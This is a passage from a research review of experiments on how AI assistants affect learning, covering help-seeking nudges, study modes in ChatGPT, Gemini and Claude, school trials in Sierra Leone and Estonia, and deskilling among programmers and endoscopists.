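People who asked for more answers did worse on the test, but this doesn't prove that asking harmed them, since people who are bad at fractions have more reason to ask. Less confident people also asked for more answers. Among Jelson's essay writers, however, confidence was almost unrelated to whether they handed over the whole task. This may be because most adults know whether they can do fractions, while a student may feel able to write an essay and still not want to.

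### Charging for help

The points scheme may have reduced requests for answers. The share of problems on which people asked for an answer was 3.3 percentage points lower on average in the reward groups, but the true effect could be anything from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of about half a percentage point. The estimate is about two thirds as large as the one for feedback, so this isn't good evidence that rewards don't work.

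The scheme cut the odds of people asking the assistant for any help on a problem by about 60 percent, and they may even have asked for fewer of the hints that carried no point penalty. One participant asked for a push in the right direction to "easily earn 5 points", though they could have kept all ten by asking for a hint. People in the reward groups also scored 3.5 points lower on the test than the others with AI, though this could be chance. A learner who gives up hints to protect his score isn't necessarily doing more of the useful thinking, and may just be stuck for longer.

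In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) charged participants small amounts of real money for help. The 124 participants, all US adults with degrees, solved logic puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object. Solving a puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, and each request cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points (1.5 or 2.7 cents).

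People made 6.7 requests on average at the lower price and 3.3 at the higher one. This large gap could easily be chance, because the number of requests varied so much between people. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did.

Once the help was gone, all three groups placed the objects about equally accurately. The group with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the group with expensive help and 92 for the group with no help. So a higher price may have prevented a loss of speed, but as with feedback on fractions, there is no good evidence that people learned more than they would have without AI.

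Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time working before their first request improved more, while the number of requests didn't predict improvement. In their model, a person who spent one more of the 20 minutes working alone would later be about 1.5 percent more accurate and 2.5 percent faster. People chose when to ask, so keener participants may have both waited longer and improved more. Still, the result suggests that a price per request targets the wrong behavior, because it discourages asking often rather than asking early. Someone who works for five minutes and then asks three questions pays more than someone who asks one question immediately.

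### Is noticing enough?

Feedback like Maier's is based on the idea that people hand over too much partly because they don't notice what they lose by doing so. Ido Roll, Vincent Aleven and their colleagues tested a similar idea long before chatbots. They added a program called the Help Tutor to a Cognitive Tutor for geometry. When a student rushed through the hints or kept guessing, the program immediately displayed a message about better ways to use help.

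Two classroom studies published in 2011, with 58 and 67 students, tested the Help Tutor. In both, students who used it made fewer mistakes in how they sought help. The second study added lessons on help-seeking, and the students still sought help better over the following month, after the Help Tutor's messages had stopped. But they didn't learn more geometry in either study.

The change lasted, so students probably weren't just obeying the messages. Perhaps they read hints more slowly without understanding them much better, or the hints weren't good enough for the extra attention to help. Either way, a tool can improve how people ask for help without improving what they learn. That is a reason to replicate Maier's small gain on the test before relying on it.

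A study of chess students gives less reason to think that awareness helps. Contractor and Reyes describe a 12-week programme in which an AI gave all students tips at key moments, and some could also ask for help at any time. They report in INSEAD Knowledge that the students who could ask learned less than half as much as the others. These students knew that they relied on the AI too much, but used it more and more as the weeks passed.

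Those students had apparently noticed the problem but been unable to act on it. Maier's participants read nine notes in one sitting. Over a term, people might learn to manage their use better, or might click past the notes without reading them.

### Making people think first

Another way is to make people pause before they see the AI's suggestion. Features that do this are called *cognitive forcing functions*, a term borrowed from research on how doctors can avoid hasty diagnoses. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them with 199 people, who had to choose ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

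People followed wrong advice less often with these features than when the AI only showed its advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most. The features also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need them least. Maier and colleagues looked for the same difference in their experiment and found no sign of it.

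However, rejecting bad advice is different from learning. In 2022 Gajos and Lena Mamykina used similar decisions about food to test what people learned. When people chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, their final decisions improved, but they learned nothing measurable. They did learn when the AI gave only an explanation and they had to reach the conclusion themselves.

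This suggests that a student is less likely to learn as much if she thinks first but still gets the answer. If an assistant makes Ines write down her claim about advertising before it offers its own, she may become a better judge of the assistant's claim. But if she can then replace hers with a finished argument, she still hasn't had to work out the reasons. The design that people learned from withheld the recommendation, which makes it closer to a guardrail.

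Maier and colleagues conclude from later studies of how people rely on AI that designers can get people to rely on it less, but find it very hard to get them to rely on it only when they should.

### Telling students how to use it

Advising students is cheaper than redesigning an assistant, and the advice can be used with whatever assistant they already have. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, tested this kind of advice with 572 students in Nottingham. According to Contractor and Reyes, the students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes to practise. One group could only browse the web, a second could also use AI, and a third could use AI after reading brief guidance. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

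Overall, neither group with AI did better or worse than the group without it. The guidance seemed to help women with high grades the most. For men and students with lower grades, the effects of AI were weaker and sometimes negative. *AI in the Classroom* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2024), the plan for the experiment, had already discussed differences in AI use by gender and ability, so Franco and colleagues had a reason to look at these groups. But splitting 572 students by gender, grades and condition leaves about 50 in each group if the splits are even, so these results need repeating.

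Some students pasted the practice questions straight into the chatbot. They attempted more questions but did worse in the exam. High-achieving women pasted questions the least. These results can't show that pasting caused the lower marks, but they are consistent with those from the Turkish classrooms.

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, found a clearer benefit in a university course in Chile. He built an econometrics assistant on ChatGPT from old lecture notes, exams and solutions, and all students could use it. Before the final exam, he sent three emails about how to study with it to about half of 289 students, chosen at random. He advised them to work step by step, as with a tutor, and to check the answers. He also gave them prompts for generating practice questions and getting feedback.

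Students assigned to get the emails scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the exam (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41). About 78 percent of them passed, compared with 65 percent of the comparison group. Business students, whose exam had two parts, gained only on the questions that required written reasoning, not on multiple choice. The effect of reading the advice may be larger, because 35 percent of the comparison group had seen it too, often through friends.

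This is the most relevant evidence that people can learn more while answers stay available. The exam mattered, nobody restricted the assistant, and 95 percent of the comparison group already studied with general tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

The evidence that students offloaded less is weaker. The assistant kept no record of individual use, so Gallegos relied on students' own reports. The share who said they used it mostly as a tutor rose from 62 to about 73 percent, though the average answer on the same scale barely changed. The share who used the assistant at all also rose, from 49 to about 60 percent. The emails may therefore have worked by getting students to do more practice questions rather than by stopping anyone from copying.

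Greater use of the assistant probably wasn't the reason by itself. Before the midterm, Gallegos had sent some students emails that mainly encouraged them to use the assistant. Use rose by about the same amount, but midterm scores rose by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The two exams aren't strictly comparable, though, because more was at stake in the final and students may have taken any advice more seriously.

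The advice may have worked in Chile and not in Nottingham because the Chilean students had more time to act on it. A student with 20 minutes to learn some Esperanto has little time to set up a series of practice tests. The Chilean emails also contained prompts that students could use immediately, so the students had to change very little about how they worked.

### Training that never mentions AI

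Students might also offload less if they were better at the thinking itself. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University wrote marketing recommendations for the university's shop. Researchers randomly assigned each class period to receive ChatGPT, an exercise in reasoning about cause and effect, both, or neither. The exercise used a game, examples and questions, and had nothing to do with AI.

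ChatGPT raised marks by almost a full point on a five-point scale. The exercise didn't raise marks, but students who did it explained more clearly why their ideas might work and when they might fail. As a group, they also came up with a wider range of ideas. Students who used ChatGPT and also did the exercise kept the higher marks and the wider range of ideas.

OpenAI presents this as evidence that AI and critical thinking complement each other. That seems right for the finished recommendations. But the article reports no later test without ChatGPT, so we don't know whether anyone learned more. It also doesn't report whether the exercise changed what students asked ChatGPT to do. OpenAI says students weren't simply handing the assignment to ChatGPT, because they had to decide what to ask and what to submit. But a student can make both decisions and still hand over the assignment, as Paul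 does when he pastes in the question and submits the reply.

### What lasted?

The experiments differ so much that their effect sizes aren't worth ranking, but it is possible to compare what changed and when the researchers last checked:

| What people got | How they used help | Later results without AI | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on their own AI use | Asked for fewer answers | Slightly better, uncertain | Same session |
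| Points for asking for less | Used less help overall | No gain | Same session |
| A higher price per request | Perhaps fewer requests | Faster than with cheap help, no more accurate | Same session |
| Help Tutor messages and lessons | Fewer mistakes in seeking help | No gain in geometry | The next month |
| Brief guidance on AI (Esperanto) | Not clear | No overall gain | Same session |
| Emails with study prompts (Chile) | More tutor-style use, by their own account | Better | Final exam |

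Making help harder to get is the least promising of these approaches. It can reduce use, but people also give up help that would have been good for them. Maier and colleagues draw a similar lesson, that guidance on what to do may help learners more than signals about what to avoid. Their experiment doesn't test this, because its notes couldn't recommend anything. The lesson is plausible because the Chilean emails, which did make recommendations, have the best result in the table, but it would be more convincing if the advice in Nottingham had also worked.

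### Why an essay is harder

Someone working through ten fraction problems has nine chances to do better after the first note, but Paul can hand over his essay's position, reasons and wording in one message. If he does, a note that appears afterwards comes too late for him to get that practice from the essay. Feedback on fractions reduced repeated requests but not first ones, so we shouldn't expect it to help him much that evening.

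Work on ChatWise, a browser extension that comments on how students use ChatGPT without changing its replies, provides some evidence of this problem. Fan and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm report that in earlier work with it, students were often less motivated to engage with the comments once ChatGPT had given them a ready-made solution. They then had 18 students use ChatWise for writing and programming and suggest improvements. One problem that came up was that a tool meant to leave decisions to students can take some away by determining when and how they should reflect.

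It might help if assistants remembered students' past requests for longer. Maier and colleagues suggest that an ordinary assistant could mention that it has solved five problems of the same kind in a week, and offer practice on the step the student keeps handing over. For Paul, it might point out that it has chosen his position in three essays this term, and ask whether he wants to choose the next one himself. It would have to recognise that his teacher wanted him to practise choosing a position, which is much harder than checking whether someone asked for 13/18. It could also ask him before it writes anything, while his answer could still change what he does. But that would add a step before he gets his essay, and people gave their worst ratings to the steps that changed their behaviour most.

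## What do the learning modes in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude achieve?

ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's learning mode are scaffolds that aim to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it to them. In trials of the ChatGPT and Gemini modes, students with a learning mode did better than students without AI in microeconomics and school mathematics, but not detectably better in neuroscience. Neither trial compared the mode with ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini. The trials also can't show who would use a learning mode by choice, and early figures from Estonia suggest that most students wouldn't do so regularly.

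### How do the modes work?

Study mode is ordinary ChatGPT with extra instructions, which the model receives before the student's first message. OpenAI wrote them with teachers and education researchers. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), the instructions call for scaffolding, guided practice and checks of understanding. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* explains that the company chose instructions over training so it could change them quickly in response to student feedback. OpenAI accepted that the mode would be inconsistent and make some mistakes, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

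Google's trial registration in the AEA RCT Registry similarly describes Guided Learning as guided questions, step-by-step support and feedback instead of direct answers. But Google has gone further by training models for teaching. Its LearnLM team first trained a separate model to teach, but found it too hard to define ideal tutoring for everyone. The team then switched to training models to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer gives them.

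Anthropic launched Claude's learning mode for universities in April 2025. It responds to students by asking questions, such as what evidence supports their conclusion. Anthropic has apparently not published a trial of it.

On a personal account, the user can turn each mode on or off. An institution can remove that choice, as Google did in its trial by locking pupils' accounts to Guided Learning.

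In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) argue that instructions alone can't make a chatbot a good tutor. Companies train assistants on answers from people told to be as complete as possible in as few turns as possible, so an instruction to hold back works against the training. Perczel and colleagues tried all three modes in dozens of conversations. The modes gave answers away, relied on multiple-choice questions, and tended to rephrase a problem when a student was confused instead of finding out why.

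These were informal tests of 2025 models, and Perczel and Chow work for a tutoring company that was training a competing model. Newer models seem to follow such instructions more strictly. In the chemistry comparison, GPT-5.6 asked a question every time it was told not to give answers, though a stuck student couldn't always use its questions.

### What does study mode do with an essay?

In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), a college writing teacher tested study mode on several subjects. It did well with specific questions. When the teacher deliberately wrote 0.000084 as 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, study mode identified the mistake and explained how to correct it.

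Study mode did worse with an essay question much like Ines's, on whether social media is good or bad for society. It said it wouldn't write the paper and encouraged the teacher to pick a side. But when the teacher picked "bad", it listed common harms to choose from without first asking for the teacher's own ideas. Then it offered a thesis sentence with three blanks for the reasons. When the teacher submitted an opening paragraph, study mode criticised it fairly, but also rewrote it as an "example".

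A student who accepted all these suggestions would have chosen a side and picked three reasons from a list, much as Alice did with VISAR, and could paste in an opening that ChatGPT wrote. The test shows that an assistant can refuse to write an essay and still do much of the thinking through its suggestions, though one teacher's test doesn't show how often this happens.

### OpenAI's trial of study mode

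OpenAI tested study mode with more than 300 college students who were preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. It randomly assigned them to three groups: one studied with traditional online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off, and the other two used slightly different versions of study mode. The sessions were nominally 40 minutes long. OpenAI reports intention-to-treat effects.

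In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15 percent higher than those without AI (for example, 69 rather than 60 out of 100). In neuroscience, the study mode groups also scored higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. OpenAI says that technical problems affected how long some of these students studied. Study mode may suit microeconomics better, or the two results may differ by chance, so quoting only the 15 percent would be a mistake.

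Even that result doesn't show that study mode teaches more than ordinary ChatGPT. At Middlebury, ordinary ChatGPT also beat having no AI. The microeconomics students averaged 69 with study mode. If they would have averaged 64 with ordinary ChatGPT, study mode's questions raised their average by five points. If they would have averaged 69 anyway, the questions added nothing, and if they would have averaged 72, the questions lowered it by three. OpenAI's trial doesn't show which of these is true. Contractor and Reyes see a related problem in much of the research, which often tests customised systems and so is less informative about the chatbots students use in practice.

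Some evidence suggests that learning modes may do better than ordinary chatbots. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in the Stanford review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, conclude that tools designed with teaching in mind show more promise than general-purpose ones, though the review found only 20 strong causal studies overall. The November update, SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counts 52 but still warns against generalising broadly from them to American schools.

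Unlike OpenAI's trial, the Turkish maths experiment compared an AI tutor with a plain chatbot. Pupils whose tutor gave hints scored five points higher in the exam than those with plain GPT-4, though the tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes. Study mode might similarly protect students who would otherwise copy, but students in OpenAI's trial were unlikely to copy because they were revising for an exam and had nothing to hand in.

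OpenAI describes these results as early and says the most important question is whether the gains last. Answering it would require testing the students later, after they had gone back to studying however they liked.

### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a longer trial that Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, an education technology organisation, ran in ordinary schools. The trial involved 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 maths classrooms across 12 schools. Half of the classrooms, chosen at random, used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The others had their usual lessons.

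The chatbot was only one part of each lesson. The teacher introduced the topic and gave pupils opening prompts to type in. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, one typing while the other took notes and helped with the thinking. The class then discussed what they had learned. A separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the before-and-after tests.

Pupils in the Guided Learning classrooms finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could be tiny or quite large, but this is better evidence than OpenAI's because the trial lasted a term and took place in real classes.

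In Sierra Leone, only 5 percent of messages came from conversations aimed at getting direct answers from Gemini, and Gemini gave a direct solution in about 2 percent of its replies. In Turkey, most opening messages to plain GPT-4 were either the pasted question or a request for the answer. A Gemini model labelled the Sierra Leone data, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap is very large. It is probably due in large part to the teachers in Sierra Leone, who wrote the opening prompts and walked around the room while pupils worked.

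The trial therefore measured the effect of a whole way of running a lesson. Google acknowledges this and calls the teachers' role as essential as Gemini's. Teachers in the comparison classrooms had received the same training but did not have Gemini. The trial did not test ordinary Gemini, which might have done as well in the same lessons or might have given pupils the answers.

Stronger pupils also gained more. The effect grew by about 0.2 for each standard deviation that a pupil started above the average, so a pupil one standard deviation above average gained an estimated 0.45, and a pupil one below gained 0.06. Google suspects that motivation, reading and digital skills held weaker pupils back. The chemistry study suggests another explanation, that a guiding question is little use to someone who can't yet take the next step. The researchers couldn't check these explanations by linking conversations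 to individual test results, because pupils shared devices.

### Who uses a learning mode without a teacher in the room?

In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of the pupils in Guided Learning classrooms reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had asked for. This is closer to an attendance rate than a measure of voluntary use, because teachers put the sessions in the timetable, and a member of staff at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems. The researchers were surprised the figure was so high, because voluntary take-up of new tools is often around 5 percent.

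Estonia provides a better test of choice, because teachers and pupils there decide how much to use the AI app they are offered. The national AI Leap programme offers it to upper secondary pupils. OpenAI and the University of Tartu designed the app, which is based on ChatGPT, to guide pupils instead of answering at once. When asked about the chemical properties of metals, the app replies with questions like "What do you already know about this topic?", according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

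Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the app became available to about 20,000 pupils in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated an account, and just under half of those, or fewer than one in five of all the pupils offered the app, used it each week. Before the programme, 64 to 90 percent of Estonian students already used commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* states that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia, which is about the number offered the app and far more than were using it in March.

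Two months is not long, and some of the obstacles were practical. A contributor to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools that spring and found that people at some of the schools didn't know how to create an account. But before the launch, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that the developers had found students didn't want the app.

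Opinions of the app are mixed. About 900 pupils tried it in autumn 2025, and Apolitical says they liked getting questions instead of answers. In a later survey, 182 respondents gave it an average of 3.07 out of 5, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education. Its net promoter score, the percentage who would warmly recommend it minus the percentage who wouldn't recommend it, was −27.5. A sample this small may not represent Estonian pupils in general. The low scores fit the prediction that people dislike added effort, although respondents may also have disliked other things about the app.

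We don't know yet whether the app helps pupils learn. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are studying nearly 20,000 pupils aged 16 to 18, using chat logs and standardised tests. Apolitical expected findings before the end of 2026, but according to the Korean summary, OpenAI's November report still had no results on learning. Every pupil was offered the app at about the same time, so the trial may have to compare versions of the app instead of comparing pupils with and without it.

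### How a good effect disappears

Low uptake makes even a very good tool look weak. Suppose a learning mode raises the scores of everyone who uses it by 0.38 standard deviations and does nothing for anyone else. That number is Google's estimate for pupils in Sierra Leone who completed 12 hours. To get the average effect of offering the mode, multiply 0.38 by the share of students who use it:

| Share taken from | Students using it | Average gain for everyone offered it |
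|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 12 hours or more | 69% | 0.26 |
| Estonia, activated an account | 39% | 0.15 |
| Estonia, used the app weekly | 19% | 0.07 |
| Typical voluntary take-up | 5% | 0.02 |

The first row matches what the trial found. In the last row, the average student would move from the 50th percentile to the 51st. An experiment would need about 40,000 students per group to detect an effect that small reliably, a hundred times as many as for an effect of 0.2. A school would not notice it, though the few students who used the mode would have gained as much as users in the first row.

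The 0.38 is probably too high. Google's calculation attributes the entire gain to pupils who used Gemini for at least 12 hours, and none to those who used it for 11. Google also estimates a gain of 0.016 per hour of use, which comes to 0.19 after 12 hours. If the benefit builds up gradually, 0.19 is the more sensible figure, and the gains in the last three rows would be about half as large.

To decide whether to turn on study mode tonight, Ines needs to know its effect on people who use it. Her university, which is deciding whether an email about study mode is enough, needs to know the effect on everyone who gets the email. OpenAI's 15 percent is an intention-to-treat effect, but it doesn't estimate the effect of such an email, because the participants had signed up for a study and had a session set aside for using the mode. Students who merely hear that the setting exists would probably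 use it much less.

### Does the user want to learn or to finish?

One way to raise uptake is to start the assistant in its learning mode, but the user's purpose is seldom clear from the request. When a pupil asks the Estonian app for an essay about Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Those questions are sensible in an app for schools, but ordinary ChatGPT can get the same request from a parent planning a museum visit or a teacher who wants a sample essay for the class to criticise.

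An assistant that guessed from the wording of a request whether the user ought to do the writing themselves would annoy a lot of people, even if it usually guessed correctly. If 20 of 100 essay requests came from students who ought to write the essay themselves, an assistant that was right 90 percent of the time would question 18 of those students and 8 people who only needed the text. If only 5 of the requests came from such students, about two thirds of the people it questioned would be people who only needed the text.

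Knowing the user is a student doesn't settle it either. Ines might want her spelling corrected so she can get on with her argument, and she would be right to find a spelling lesson irritating. Paul may want two incompatible things: to finish by ten tonight and to be able to argue well by June. The physics students who thought they asked AI for solutions too often were in his position.

### What the companies' own rules say

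In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude for things they can't do themselves, but says it matters whether, on reflection, they would endorse that reliance. For example, someone who asks for help with code may or may not want to learn to program. Claude is also meant to consider whether it can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in the person's long-term interest.

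That describes the problem well, but Claude still has to work out what Paul would want on reflection, and his message contains only an essay question. Claude will write the essay if it takes the request at face value. If it infers from the wording that this is homework, it has to decide whether Paul would rather practice writing it himself, and he is unlikely to welcome being asked.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, treats tutoring as a question of whose instructions take priority. In an example from the first version, dated May 2024, a developer has told the model to give a maths student hints instead of full solutions, and the student tells it to ignore that and solve the problem. The model should keep working through the problem with the student, because the developer's instructions outrank the user's. A school that sets up its own tutor can therefore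 insist on hints. Paul uses a personal account, where no school sets the instructions, so he can just turn study mode off.

### Should assistants scaffold by default?

Every assistant already has a default, which is currently to produce what the user asked for in most cases, and this suits people who want to finish. The case for making learning modes the default instead is that if they stay optional, the people who turn them on will mostly be those who would have thought for themselves anyway. People also tend to choose aids that save effort even when this leaves them worse off, so what they choose late at night may be a poor guide to what they want overall. And a student who learns to argue can later do more without help, including judging whether an assistant's argument is any good. On this view, that benefit justifies asking the student a few questions.

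The main objection is that an adult who asks for a letter should get one. She may already write well or not want to learn, and a company that decides she needs the practice is being paternalistic. The assistant also has very little information to justify overruling her. Each unwanted question takes up her time, and the burden would be greatest for people who are short of time or struggling with the language.

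Supporters can reply that anyone could override the default by saying "just write it", but the students it is meant for may override it too. Half of the programming students in Kapoor and colleagues' study used the button that switched off their chatbot's restriction, and the weakest students were the most likely to use it every time. Making the default harder to override would help with Paul but make it worse for the woman with the letter. An assistant that serves both can't avoid that trade-off entirely.

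Scaffolding by default is much easier to justify in accounts that a school provides. Pupils use those accounts for schoolwork, so there is rarely doubt about whether they are meant to be learning, and a teacher can specify which part of an essay they should practise. But Paul can still use his own ChatGPT account at home, to which the school's setting doesn't apply.

Teachers may also be able to reach students who have AI do their assignments. In a 2026 survey of 5,000 students in ten European countries, 36 percent of those without guidance from a teacher did this, compared with 18 percent of those with guidance, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*. Teachers who give guidance may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that guidance caused the difference. But a teacher can tell students what an assignment is for, and the assistant lacks that information.

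OpenAI or Google could test the effect of making the learning mode the default. They could randomly start some student accounts in that mode and others in the ordinary one, let all students switch freely, and give both groups an unaided test at the end of term. That would show how many students turn the learning mode off, and whether it helps those who never get around to switching.

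## Do findings about students apply to adults at work?

Findings about students apply best to adults who are still learning the skill they hand over, and poorly to those who only need the result. Suppose Paul has graduated and runs a bicycle shop, and he has an assistant write to his landlord about a leaking roof. The assistant does as much of the thinking as it did for his essay, but Paul isn't skipping an exercise, because he only needs the letter to get the roof fixed.

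Ines writes policy briefs for a city council. The council mainly wants good briefs, but she is new to the job and still learning to write them. In ten years, she will need to maintain that skill rather than build it. Her colleagues range from trainees to specialists, and the expertise reversal effect applies to adults too, so guidance that helps the trainees may only slow down the specialists. No teacher will make her write without AI, so her own writing skills could decline without anyone noticing.

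### Building a skill and keeping one

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for an expert who stops practising and gets worse, and "never-skilling" for a novice who never gets good. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. In Bjork and Bjork's terms, a rusty expert should mostly have lost retrieval strength, which some practice would restore, while a novice who let AI do the work from the start has little skill to restore.

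*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use show, on a very large scale, people using skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. Controlled studies can measure new skills, but only in small groups. A rise in a firm's output after it adopts AI doesn't show how much its trainees are learning.

### Adults doing schoolwork

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 US adults recruited online. In the first two, people worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar with each problem and its solution already loaded, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes they lost access to the assistant, and everyone did three more problems alone. The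 third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. For one question, people read two short texts on whether esports are sports and chose how the second author would respond to the first.

These are the results for the three unaided problems, from the October 2026 version of the paper:

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct after AI | Correct without AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI |
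|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. They also skipped more problems, by 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42.

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking GPT-5. The exclusions removed 26 percent of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this with a test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points, or about a fifth of a question.

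The evidence that people gave up more easily is weaker. In the second experiment, the largest of the three, the difference in skipping wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.239). The remaining evidence comes from the first experiment, which was flawed, and the reading experiment, which also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip. The paper calls the pattern robust, which is fair for the wrong answers but too strong for the skipping.

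In the second experiment, 61 percent of people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. This difference doesn't establish that getting answers hurt performance. People who chose to use the assistant differently probably also differed in something else, such as how hard they tried, although they had done about equally well on the earlier test. People who had the assistant but said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent, while the group that never had it solved 77 percent, and AI use can't explain that gap because neither group relied on it.

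The 61 percent isn't a good estimate of how many people delegate at work, either, because participants were told to feel free to ask for answers and their pay didn't depend on getting anything right.

Some of the loss is missed practice. People without AI had just worked through the practice problems themselves, and one of the three final fraction problems was identical to a practice problem. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort, but they didn't test this explanation. They also tested everyone within minutes of removing the assistant, so the effect might have worn off within hours.

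The experiments tested adults on schoolwork. Liu and colleagues defend this choice of tasks by pointing out that pupils need fractions before they can learn algebra, which is a reason to worry about children. The experiments show that adults can lose practice too, but they are much weaker evidence that a bookkeeper who skips a sum in a paid survey would skip one in a client's accounts.

### Learning a new tool on the job

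In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) chose a task closer to real work. Programmers often have to learn a new library, a package of ready-made code. According to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but didn't know Trio, a library for programs that run several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some could use an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct version if asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

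The engineers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group's average was therefore about a quarter lower, though Anthropic describes the gap of 17 percentage points as 17 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them, and Anthropic suspects that this taught them to find errors. AI saved only about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

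Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How engineers used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
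| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check their code and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 percent. But as with the Middlebury students, people chose how to use the assistant. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 percent comes from only two engineers. Anthropic doesn't claim that the way people used AI caused their scores.

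Still, two of the rows count against simple rules about AI use. The two engineers in the first row had the assistant write their code, just as the delegators did, but then asked it questions about the code, which made the code something like a worked example. Those in the last row worked hard and took the longest, but they kept asking for help, the assistant solved the problems, and they learned the least.

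The quiz came straight after the task, so it measured what people understood that day, not what they would know after a month with Trio. Some of what it tested may also matter less at work than in a course, because a programmer can look up a forgotten command. But someone who has an assistant write code still has to notice when the code is wrong, and these engineers were weakest at finding errors.

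Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learn less deeply through AI than through reading, research and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer had to ask senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked, but only about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. This saves senior colleagues time but gives them fewer chances to see what a junior doesn't understand.

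### Do experienced doctors lose a skill they already have?

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist steers a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres on days when this AI was off.

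The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, the AI was on or off depending on the date. Over the next three months, the same doctors found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

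The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed. Switching the AI on and off at random doesn't solve this, because the study compares the months before doctors got AI with the months after. The later patients were about three years younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They couldn't adjust fully for why patients had come, because the reason was missing from the records for more than a third of them.

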